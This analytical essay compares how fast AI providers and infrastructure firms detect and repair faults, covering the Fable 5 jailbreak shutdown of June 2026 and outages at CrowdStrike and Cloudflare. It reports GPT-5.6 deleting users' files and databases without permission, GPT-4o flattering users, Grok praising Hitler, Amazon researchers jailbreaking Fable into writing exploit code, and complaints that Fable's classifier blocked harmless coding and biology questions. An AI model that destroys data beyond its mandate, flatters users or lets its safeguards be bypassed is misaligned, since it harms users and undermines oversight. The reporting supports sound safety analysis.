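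xAI's account covers only one night of a longer problem. PolitiFact notes that Musk had announced an improved Grok on 4 July, that it had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted two months earlier, and that in February users found that someone had manipulated its answers about who spreads misinformation. A week after the Hitler posts, The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported yet another change to the instructions, this time because the new model was looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI could repair each fault quickly and still keep producing new ones.

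Companies fix faults much faster when the faults produce error messages. The day after xAI switched Grok off, OpenAI sent a faulty code change to some of its servers. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) reports that the change disrupted the model for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search function for about 35 before engineers reversed it.

A fault that worsens a model's answers without stopping the service can last for weeks. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) describes a bug that worsened a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025, and another that affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that an earlier bug affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

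Faults in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, lasted even longer. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) describes an investigation into complaints that had grown since mid-September 2025, although the company's own usage figures showed no problem. The team found no single large cause but several small faults, including a bug that made the model change language mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions, and published its findings on 31 October.

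The Codex program still had a serious fault. Since 1 October, one of its security routines had been deleting settings that some users' scientific software needed, making that software between 11 and 300 times slower. The routine ran before OpenAI's diagnostic tools started, so they could not detect it. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch recounts how he traced the fault as an ordinary user and reported it on 8 January 2026. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. Fitch's page is partly an advertisement to employers, but it reproduces OpenAI's release notes thanking him for the investigation. He could find the cause because the code that runs on users' computers is public, but nobody outside OpenAI could have traced a fault on its servers in the same way.

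### Faults with no version to go back to

When OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, the company could not fix the fault just by reversing a change. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the scoring unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. The habit then spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI found the connection only after the habit got worse in GPT-5.4. It withdrew the personality in March 2026 and corrected the training, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too. In Codex, OpenAI had to suppress it with an instruction to the model.

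A few mentions of goblins are harmless, but a harmful habit could spread through training in the same way. By the time a company understands such a fault, the previous and next versions of the model may have it too.

GPT-5.6 had a more damaging fault. Gizchina's *OpenAI’s New GPT-5.6 Sol Wants to Fix AI’s Biggest Cost Problem* (2026) reported its launch on 10 July 2026. A 12 July entry in the OECD's international incident database, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), records developers' complaints that the model had deleted files and entire databases without permission. On 16 July, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, describing "a handful of reports", mostly from people who had given the model full access to their computers with the usual protections off. He said the model would try to make a temporary folder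 by changing the setting for the user's home folder, and then delete the real home folder by mistake.

eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that OpenAI's own tests had already found GPT-5.6 Sol slightly more likely than GPT-5.5 to alter data it should have left alone. Techzine reported that the company offered a mitigation along with its explanation, but patching the model could not restore deleted databases.

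### The exposure times compared

| Fault | Reached users | Company recognized it | First mitigation | Full repair | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | 27 April, new instructions | About 29 April | 5 days |
| Grok: praise of Hitler | 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. | 8 July, morning | 8 July, 3:13 p.m., switched off | By 11 July | 16 hours |
| GPT-4.1 mini and ChatGPT search: errors | 9 July 2025 | Same hour | Same hour, change reversed | Same hour | 20–35 minutes |
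| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1: worse answers | 2025 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 56.5 hours |
| Claude Sonnet 4: worse answers | 5 August 2025 | About early September | 4 September | 4 September | 30 days |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4: worse answers | 26 August 2025 | About early September | 5 September | 5 September | 10 days |
| Codex: deleted settings | 1 October 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 9 January | 9 January, then users had to update | 100 days or more |
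| Goblins | November 2025 or earlier | November; cause found months later | March 2026, personality withdrawn | Still in GPT-5.5 in April | 5 months or more |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Complaints came soon after | Notices about the setting | 7 April | 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Cause took over a week to find | 10 April | 10 April | 15 days |
| Claude Code: short answers | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April | 20 April | 4 days |
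| GPT-5.6: deleted files | By 10 July 2026 | By 16 July | Not dated | Not dated | 6 days or more |

Companies usually reversed a change within a day of deciding to. They took days or weeks to discover that they needed to, and in the Codex case this took 99 of the 100 days. The median exposure is about a week, excluding the goblin and deleted-file cases, which have no clear end date. The earlier worked comparison gave the host half a day to detect and repair each flaw. On these figures, that is realistic for obvious failures but much too short for subtle ones.

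The faults that lasted longest seem less alarming because they affected fewer people. The Sonnet 4 bug worsened a small percentage of answers, and the Codex fault slowed only certain kinds of software. The flattery and the Hitler posts were much easier to notice, and both ended within days. Widespread faults probably get more complaints and end sooner, which somewhat reduces the danger of everyone sharing one model. But the flattery reached a very large number of people before anyone stopped it.

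Most of these faults also came from a change the host had made to a working product. The owner of a downloaded model would have had them only by choosing to install the change. In the worked comparison they belong with the bad updates, which count against hosting. They provide little evidence about how quickly hosts repair faults that were present from the start. The goblins and the deleted files are the closest examples of such faults, and neither had a quick, complete repair.

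### Who noticed

Supporters of hosting can reply that these faults might have gone unnoticed without central records and a central place to complain. OpenAI traced the mentions of goblins by counting words across ChatGPT's traffic. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of those mentions, a pattern that no individual user could have seen. The Codex team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Nobody collects comparable records from thousands of downloaded copies.

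The reply holds for diagnosis but is weaker for detection. In several of these cases users complained first, and the company then used its records to find the cause. Anthropic says that people who sent in reports or posted reproducible examples ultimately made its repairs possible. Owners of downloaded models can report problems too, and because their copy stays the same until they change it, they can run the old and new versions side by side. Someone who suspects that a hosted model has got worse often has no old version to compare it with.

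OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to notice faults sooner. During its investigation, the Codex team moved everyone at OpenAI to the setup that customers use, and Anthropic plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. Anthropic also promised gradual rollouts and longer trials for changes that might make Claude less capable. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over bad behaviour even when the numbers looked good. These changes are sensible, but gradual rollouts also slow repairs if a company applies them to every change.

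### The faults that are missing

The company or an outsider publicly described every fault in the table. A fault that nobody has noticed has no end date and can't be listed, so the true exposure times may be longer. Without Fitch, the Codex fault might have been missing from the table for much longer.

The table is also biased in the other direction, because companies have little reason to write a long public account of a mistake that they caught in ten minutes or stopped during a trial. If such cases are common, hosts are faster on average than the table suggests, but nobody outside the companies knows how many there are.

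Complaints are also a poor way to detect misuse, which is the most important concern in the argument for hosted-only release. People complained about Claude Code because it was failing them, but someone who gets a model to help with a weapon has no reason to complain.

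## The shutdown and repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic's two newest models for fear of misuse. The company switched them off worldwide, trained a new safeguard and restored both in less than three weeks. This is the only known case of a company withdrawing, patching and restoring a frontier model because of a jailbreak.

### From release to shutdown

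Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers use to break in, better than all but the most skilled human experts. It was available only to a small group of organizations that defend important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

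Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon got past some of Fable's safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about this on Thursday evening, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. According to a source at Anthropic, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not describe. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company.

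The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country or to any foreign person anywhere (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Under US rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its other models online.

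That evening Willison (2026) had a script send Fable a short message about once a minute. Fable stopped working at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, and users got an error message with instructions to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable in place. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands, and Fable came back the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances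 had persuaded officials.

### The repair and the safety margin

Anthropic worked with the government to train a safety classifier that recognizes the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

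The 99% figure covers one technique. Anthropic's post gives no figure for variants of that technique or for unfamiliar attacks, which were the harder tests in the earlier experiments. The Executive Brief's *White House tells Anthropic to block jailbreaks for Fable 5 release* summarizes a WIRED report that officials at first insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, a standard that security experts called impossible.

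The patch also made Fable less useful. Anthropic warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, some users complained of tighter limits on coding and of blocked questions about basic biology. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms, but without a published rate for them, it is hard to judge how much usefulness was lost.

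These refusals are partly deliberate. Cybersecurity requests range from clearly harmless ones, such as fixing a known flaw, to clearly harmful ones, such as writing ransomware, and a classifier cannot judge every request correctly. If it blocked only requests that looked harmful, it would let through dangerous ones that looked innocent. Anthropic therefore has it also block some requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attackers but also frustrates more programmers. At launch, Fable's margin was already much wider than any earlier Claude model's.

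The margin also shapes how Anthropic judges jailbreaks. If a jailbreak gets the model to do something within the margin, the classifier has failed but the user has gained little that is dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful task, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every Fable jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor. That label fits the search for vulnerabilities better than the exploit code, because Anthropic's list of Fable's intended restrictions, published on 2 July, includes exploit development among the high-risk activities it aims to block.

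### The argument over the danger

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could provide the same help. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far less capable than Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model.

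Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the researchers had mostly asked for ordinary defensive work. A model has to find a fault in code before it can repair it, and an attacker can also use that knowledge. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports that she thought nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. She was apparently wrong that it couldn't be fixed, at least for the specific technique, but the extra refusals support her claim about the harm to defenders.

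Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They agreed that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but disputed that they were uniquely good at it. They argued that the shutdown took the best tools away from defenders while foreign adversaries kept improving theirs.

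Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) recounts the administration's opposing view of the jailbreak, which David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave on X. Fable's safeguards kept the public from the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself had wanted regulated as a cyberweapon, so Sacks thought that any way around them was serious. An official told Axios that no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos. On this view, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't address the worry about what else the technique might unlock. Anthropic replies that the jailbreak exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

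The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports the White House's claim that it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. Anthropic says officials did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. If Chinese access was a large part of their concern, a new classifier on Fable would have done little to address it.

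Sacks's most damaging charge was that the government asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In the Fox Business article *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accuses the company of not taking the request seriously enough. In the same article, a source close to Anthropic says the first call included no details and the company never refused to fix anything.

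These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that Anthropic left the model online after the first demand and argued that the bypass was minor. Officials could reasonably call that a refusal to withdraw the model, but it does not necessarily mean Anthropic refused to repair it, since 90 minutes is far too short to train and test a classifier. Anthropic's complaint about missing details is weaker if it already had Amazon's report by then, but Kahn could not establish when Amazon first contacted the company.

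### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, and is refining it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four points.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do as much | It speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
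| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.

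Under that rule, Amazon's technique would rate CJS-0 by Anthropic's reckoning, however easy it was to use, because it gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. An official who believed that it gave access to Mythos's abilities would give it a high score for capability gain and probably a high total. The scale would not have ended the argument, but it would have narrowed it to how much capability the technique added, which independent testers could determine.

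Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak of a hosted model therefore becomes less severe on this scale as other models, including downloadable ones, gain the same abilities.

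This is a sensible measure of what a recall could prevent, since withdrawing one model achieves little if ten others offer the same help. But a dangerous weakness shared by all the leading models could score zero for each of them, and no developer would have to act first. Developers also benefit from low scores for their own products, which is a good reason to have someone else do the scoring.

### Who may order a shutdown

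On 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, the administration issued an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. For Fable, the Commerce Department used export law instead. Lutnick cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

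Lawyers doubted that either covered a hosted model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The firm also found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule against every foreigner in the world. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a user sends Fable a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights or the code.

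The government could respond that giving access to the model amounts to releasing it, because access makes distillation possible. According to the essay, this argument is unconvincing because the export rules for foreigners inside the US already exempt finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from them.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a judge to cancel the directive. Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had relied on, whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access could return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

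Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, testified at a House hearing that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said that no such review was required. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignored the June scheme. This may make the scheme less voluntary in practice.

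Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, made the sharpest criticism of the procedure. His *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that officials were trying to govern the model while the power to switch it off had no rules. He accepts that the model's abilities are real and that an order can gain time, but he found no published threshold that Fable had crossed, no technical finding, no way to contest the decision and no independent review. Krikorian has an interest in access, since Mozilla had used an earlier version of Mythos to find and fix 271 bugs in a single release of its Firefox browser. But his point about procedure does not depend on that interest, and it would hold even if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks believed.

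Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Requiring officials to hear appeals first could delay a recall, which is valuable because it is fast. A better rule might let officials act at once but require them to give written reasons immediately, with an independent review within a few days. The order would lapse unless the reviewers upheld it.

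### What the recall achieved

Once Anthropic decided to comply, hosting worked as its supporters expect. The company withdrew a frontier model worldwide in one evening and later added a new classifier for every user. Nobody could have done either to the downloaded copies of Kimi K2.7.

The case is weaker evidence of fast detection or repair. Amazon's researchers found the bypass, although Anthropic had begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks. Fable was then offline for more than 18 days, which included negotiations with the government as well as engineering. Anthropic has not published how long the classifier took to train.

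Whether the recall improved safety much depends on whether Anthropic or the administration was right about the jailbreak. If Anthropic was right, the recall added almost no safety, because attackers could get the same help from Kimi K2.7 throughout. The patch also changed little in that case, because it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could also find the same flaws. If the administration was right, the recall kept much stronger abilities away from the public until Anthropic had closed one known route to them.

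Mythos may not have been far ahead of its competitors. Krikorian cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and an earlier version of Mythos completed it in three. Ten attempts are too few to establish a difference between the models. GPT-5.5 is also a hosted model, so the result does not show that any downloadable model had caught up. It does suggest that withdrawing one company's model would have delayed a determined attacker only briefly.

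Most relevant to the objection, Lutnick's order restricted foreigners, but Americans lost access too. A more careful identity check might have let Americans keep access, but Anthropic would have needed it in place before the order arrived. Customers had no say and almost no warning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies whose software called Fable might lose service. It also advised them to check their own policies and any sector-specific rules before switching to another model, but an abrupt cut-off does not allow time for those checks.

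The damage was probably modest compared with what a shutdown could cause. Fable had been available for less than four days, and Opus 4.8 was ready to replace it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said UK hospitals had already been using Fable, but they can hardly have come to depend on it by then. An order to withdraw a model after a year of use, or all of a provider's models together, would be much more disruptive.

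Keeping a second American provider in reserve might not help with an order like this one. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July. Nolan quotes French politicians who concluded that a country relying on foreign AI can be unplugged overnight. The US government can restrict a French customer's access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though they are separate companies with separate servers.

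## Outages caused by updates sent to everyone at once

The order against Fable deliberately took a hosted model away from everyone, but a provider can do the same by accident if it sends out an update that breaks its own service. The most detailed accounts of such accidents come from companies that protect other organizations' computers and websites. Like the host of an AI model, they have to respond quickly to new attacks, so they built channels that can change every customer's protection almost at once. Those channels have caused several worldwide failures since 2024.

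### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs on customers' own machines and watches for signs of an attack. New versions of the program go through a staged rollout, first to CrowdStrike's staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers can use version pinning to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike also sent out "Rapid Response Content", updates to the patterns of behaviour that the program looks for, without staged rollout or version pinning. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says these updates were meant to keep up with changing threats, and stresses that they contain configuration data, not code.

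At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon security software new patterns for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes that followed to a mismatch between patterns of this type, which were defined as having 21 fields, and Falcon, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for months because every earlier pattern had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. One of the new patterns required a specific value in that field, and Falcon crashed when it tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. Because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the whole machine crashed too.

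CrowdStrike's automated tests had missed the mismatch because they also used a wildcard in the last field. The tool that checked new patterns was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. Four earlier patterns of the same type had worked, but none had used the faulty field, so their success gave the company too much confidence.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, and machines that connected later were unharmed. By then it had hit about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The withdrawal did little for those machines because the faulty file was already on their disks. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so a machine would usually crash again before it could fetch a correction. The repair was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike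 outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. The outage hit airlines, health care organizations and government agencies, among others, and TechTarget reported that the effects continued into the following week. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again.

Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the damage was so great because many of them belonged to businesses that run critical services. In 2003, Geer and colleagues proposed capping any operating system's share of a critical industry at 50%. That cap would not have prevented the outage, because the shared fault was in a security product installed on top of the operating system. Similarly, an AI model with a small share of all chatbot users could still be the one that most hospitals rely on.

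### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for other companies' websites and filters out attacks. One of its filters is a machine-learning classifier that estimates whether a visitor is a person or a bot. The classifier depends on a file of traits to look for. Because bot operators change tactics quickly, Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network.

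On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions caused Cloudflare's bot-detection file to list many traits twice. This pushed the file over its limit of 200 traits, although only about 60 were normally in use (Cloudflare, 2025). The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software could not handle the error and stopped serving pages. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also blocked people.

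Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. While only part of the database had the change, the file was sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down too. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors, once engineers had restored an older file. Making the database change in stages had offered little protection because the resulting file was sent to everyone at once.

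During the outage, many customers could not change their Cloudflare settings to work around the problem. The login page relied on another Cloudflare product that was also down, which locked out anyone who was not already logged in.

The next outage came 17 days later, while the company was protecting customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Its engineers raised the amount of data that the filter could hold from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte so that it could inspect more of each incoming request, and they rolled this change out gradually. They then found that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through a system that changes settings on every server within seconds.

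Cloudflare staff disabled the rule with an established emergency switch, but nobody had ever used the switch on a rule that runs another set of rules, as this one did. The older traffic software skipped the rule as intended, then failed when it tried to read results that did not exist. The mistake had been in the code for years. According to Cloudflare (2025), about 28% of the web traffic it serves failed for 25 minutes. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident after three minutes. They reversed the change 21 minutes later, and the reversal took a minute to reach the whole network.

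The change that caused the outage, turning off the testing tool, protected nobody and could have waited. Cloudflare rolled out the larger limit slowly, even though that change did protect customers. After the November outage, the company had promised customers that it would stop single updates from doing such widespread damage, but it had not finished the work.

Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software only because it was moving from one to the other, but having both limited the damage. In November, the older version did not produce the error pages, and in December, the newer one was unaffected. A single provider can therefore have some of the diversity that critics of monoculture want, although two versions made by the same company probably share more flaws than two companies' products would.

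### Code in stages, settings all at once

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 had a similar cause. Google had introduced new code region by region for checking customers' quotas, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. Later, a policy with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the program everywhere, according to Google's report (quoted in Willison, 2025). In another passage, quoted by the ticketing-software company Ventrata, Google says it would have caught the fault if it had put the new code behind a switch for enabling features gradually. The outage lasted about three hours, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*. Most regions were stable within two hours, but one took longer because so many programs were repeating their failed requests.

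CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Google all released programs in stages but sent the data that controlled those programs to everyone at once. An AI provider may do the same with instructions and classifiers, which are so easy to change that developers are tempted to test them less than the model's weights. Something similar happened at xAI, whose tests missed the instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler.

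When Cloudflare's software receives bad data, it now keeps the last good version where possible (Cloudflare, 2026). If there is none, it either lets traffic through without the filter or blocks it, depending on which would do less harm. The bot filter lets traffic through, since a few extra bots are better than an outage. The choice is harder for the host of a frontier model. If the classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons fails, answering every request without it could be much worse than answering none. Such a host should probably accept an outage, and it has even more reason than Cloudflare to keep the last good version ready.

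### Why some recoveries took minutes and others days

| Faulty update | Reach | Stopped after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 8.5 million machines | 78 minutes | About 99% of installations online within ten days |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Most of its core traffic | About 3 hours | Most services at once, the rest within 6 hours of the start |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 28% of its web traffic | 24 minutes | 1 minute later |
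| Cloudflare, 20 February 2026 | 25% of customers' own address blocks | 50 minutes | About 5 hours after the start |

Cloudflare recovered from its December outage faster than CrowdStrike did from its own, mainly because of where the faulty software was. Cloudflare's was on its own servers, which could still receive new settings while they were failing, whereas CrowdStrike's was on millions of machines that had stopped responding. CrowdStrike also took about three times as long to withdraw its update, but this explains little of the difference. A hosted model is much more like Cloudflare's software, because its weights, instructions and classifiers are all on the provider's servers.

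A program that uses a hosted model may itself run partly on users' computers, as the coding agent Codex does. The fix for a Codex bug involving deleted settings reached users only when they updated the program. If an update to such a program stopped computers from starting, the provider would have the same problem as CrowdStrike, which could not repair many of the affected computers remotely.

A provider can quickly reverse a change, even on its own servers, only if it still has what the change replaced. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a program that Cloudflare wrote, as part of an effort to make changes safer, to remove internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. A badly written query gave the program a list of every address that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and it began deleting them all. It worked through the list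 step by step, so an engineer could stop it after it had removed about a quarter of the address blocks. Some customers then restored their own service through Cloudflare's website. But for about 300 blocks, the program had also deleted the associated settings, and restoring them took until late evening.

### PHP, October 2026

About 70% of websites use PHP, a free programming language, and no single company runs it for all of them. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects statements telling administrators to get the new version from their hosting company or operating system supplier. One of PHP's core developers said that only updating would fix the problem.

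In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), The PHP Foundation, which funds much of this work, says one of its developers found the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024. Every repair the security team considered had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many add-ons. The team decided by consensus, could not agree and feared releasing the wrong fix. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif separately reported the underlying fault, and Calif showed that attackers could exploit it. The fix came out 71 days later. The foundation blames the delay before those reports on the team's decision-making and lack of resources. Unlike Cloudflare, PHP's developers cannot take back an update once people have installed it, which probably added to the delay.

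The biggest hosting companies got PHP's fixes before the public by prior arrangement, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*. Nobody controls PHP centrally, but it was easier to patch because much of its use was concentrated. Cloudflare also turned on a filter for its customers before the flaws became public (Cloudflare, 2026). EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026) gives the time as 03:02 UTC on 21 October, hours before PHP's release. Site owners got that protection without doing anything, though they still had to update PHP.

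*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempted attack came on 17 October, before the patch, and that mass activity began soon after its release. Anyone can read a fix to open-source software and work out what was wrong, so publishing it also helps attackers find servers that lack it. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had yet succeeded. Japanese banks still went offline. Six days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out.

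Much of the web was still vulnerable on 30 October, when Whittaker expected patching to continue for some time because PHP is decentralized and deeply embedded in other products. The October fix was also incomplete. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that a further release on 19 November corrected it, so operators who had installed the October fix had to update again, and those who hadn't were now two fixes behind.

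The mass break-ins many people feared had not happened by the end of October. Whittaker credits both the early distribution of the fixes and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Slow uptake did less visible damage here than CrowdStrike's faulty update, which was out for 78 minutes. One comparison isn't enough to show which danger is usually worse, and slow patching did let the Slammer worm spread. Hosting would have shortened only part of PHP's exposure, because a central provider could have eliminated the weeks people took to install the fixes but might have been just as slow to choose a repair.

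### How long to wait

Staged rollout lowers the risk that a bad update will reach everyone, but it leaves most users exposed to the original flaw for longer. Suppose a provider sends a repair to a small group, waits w hours and then sends it to everyone else. Let q be the chance that the update is bad, k the chance that the trial catches the problem, and B the harm a bad update does to each user, measured in hours of exposure to the original flaw. If harm simply adds up across users, waiting is worthwhile when

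q·k·B > w

The following numbers are invented. One update in 1,000 is bad, a trial catches 90% of bad updates, and an hour without the service is as harmful as 100 hours of exposure to the flaw.

- If recovery takes three days, B is 7,200, and it is worth waiting up to about six and a half hours.
- If the provider can reverse the update in 25 minutes, B is about 42, and it is worth waiting only about two minutes.
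- If recovery takes three days but attackers are already exploiting the flaw, so that an hour of exposure is as bad as an hour without the service, B falls to 72 and the limit is about four minutes.

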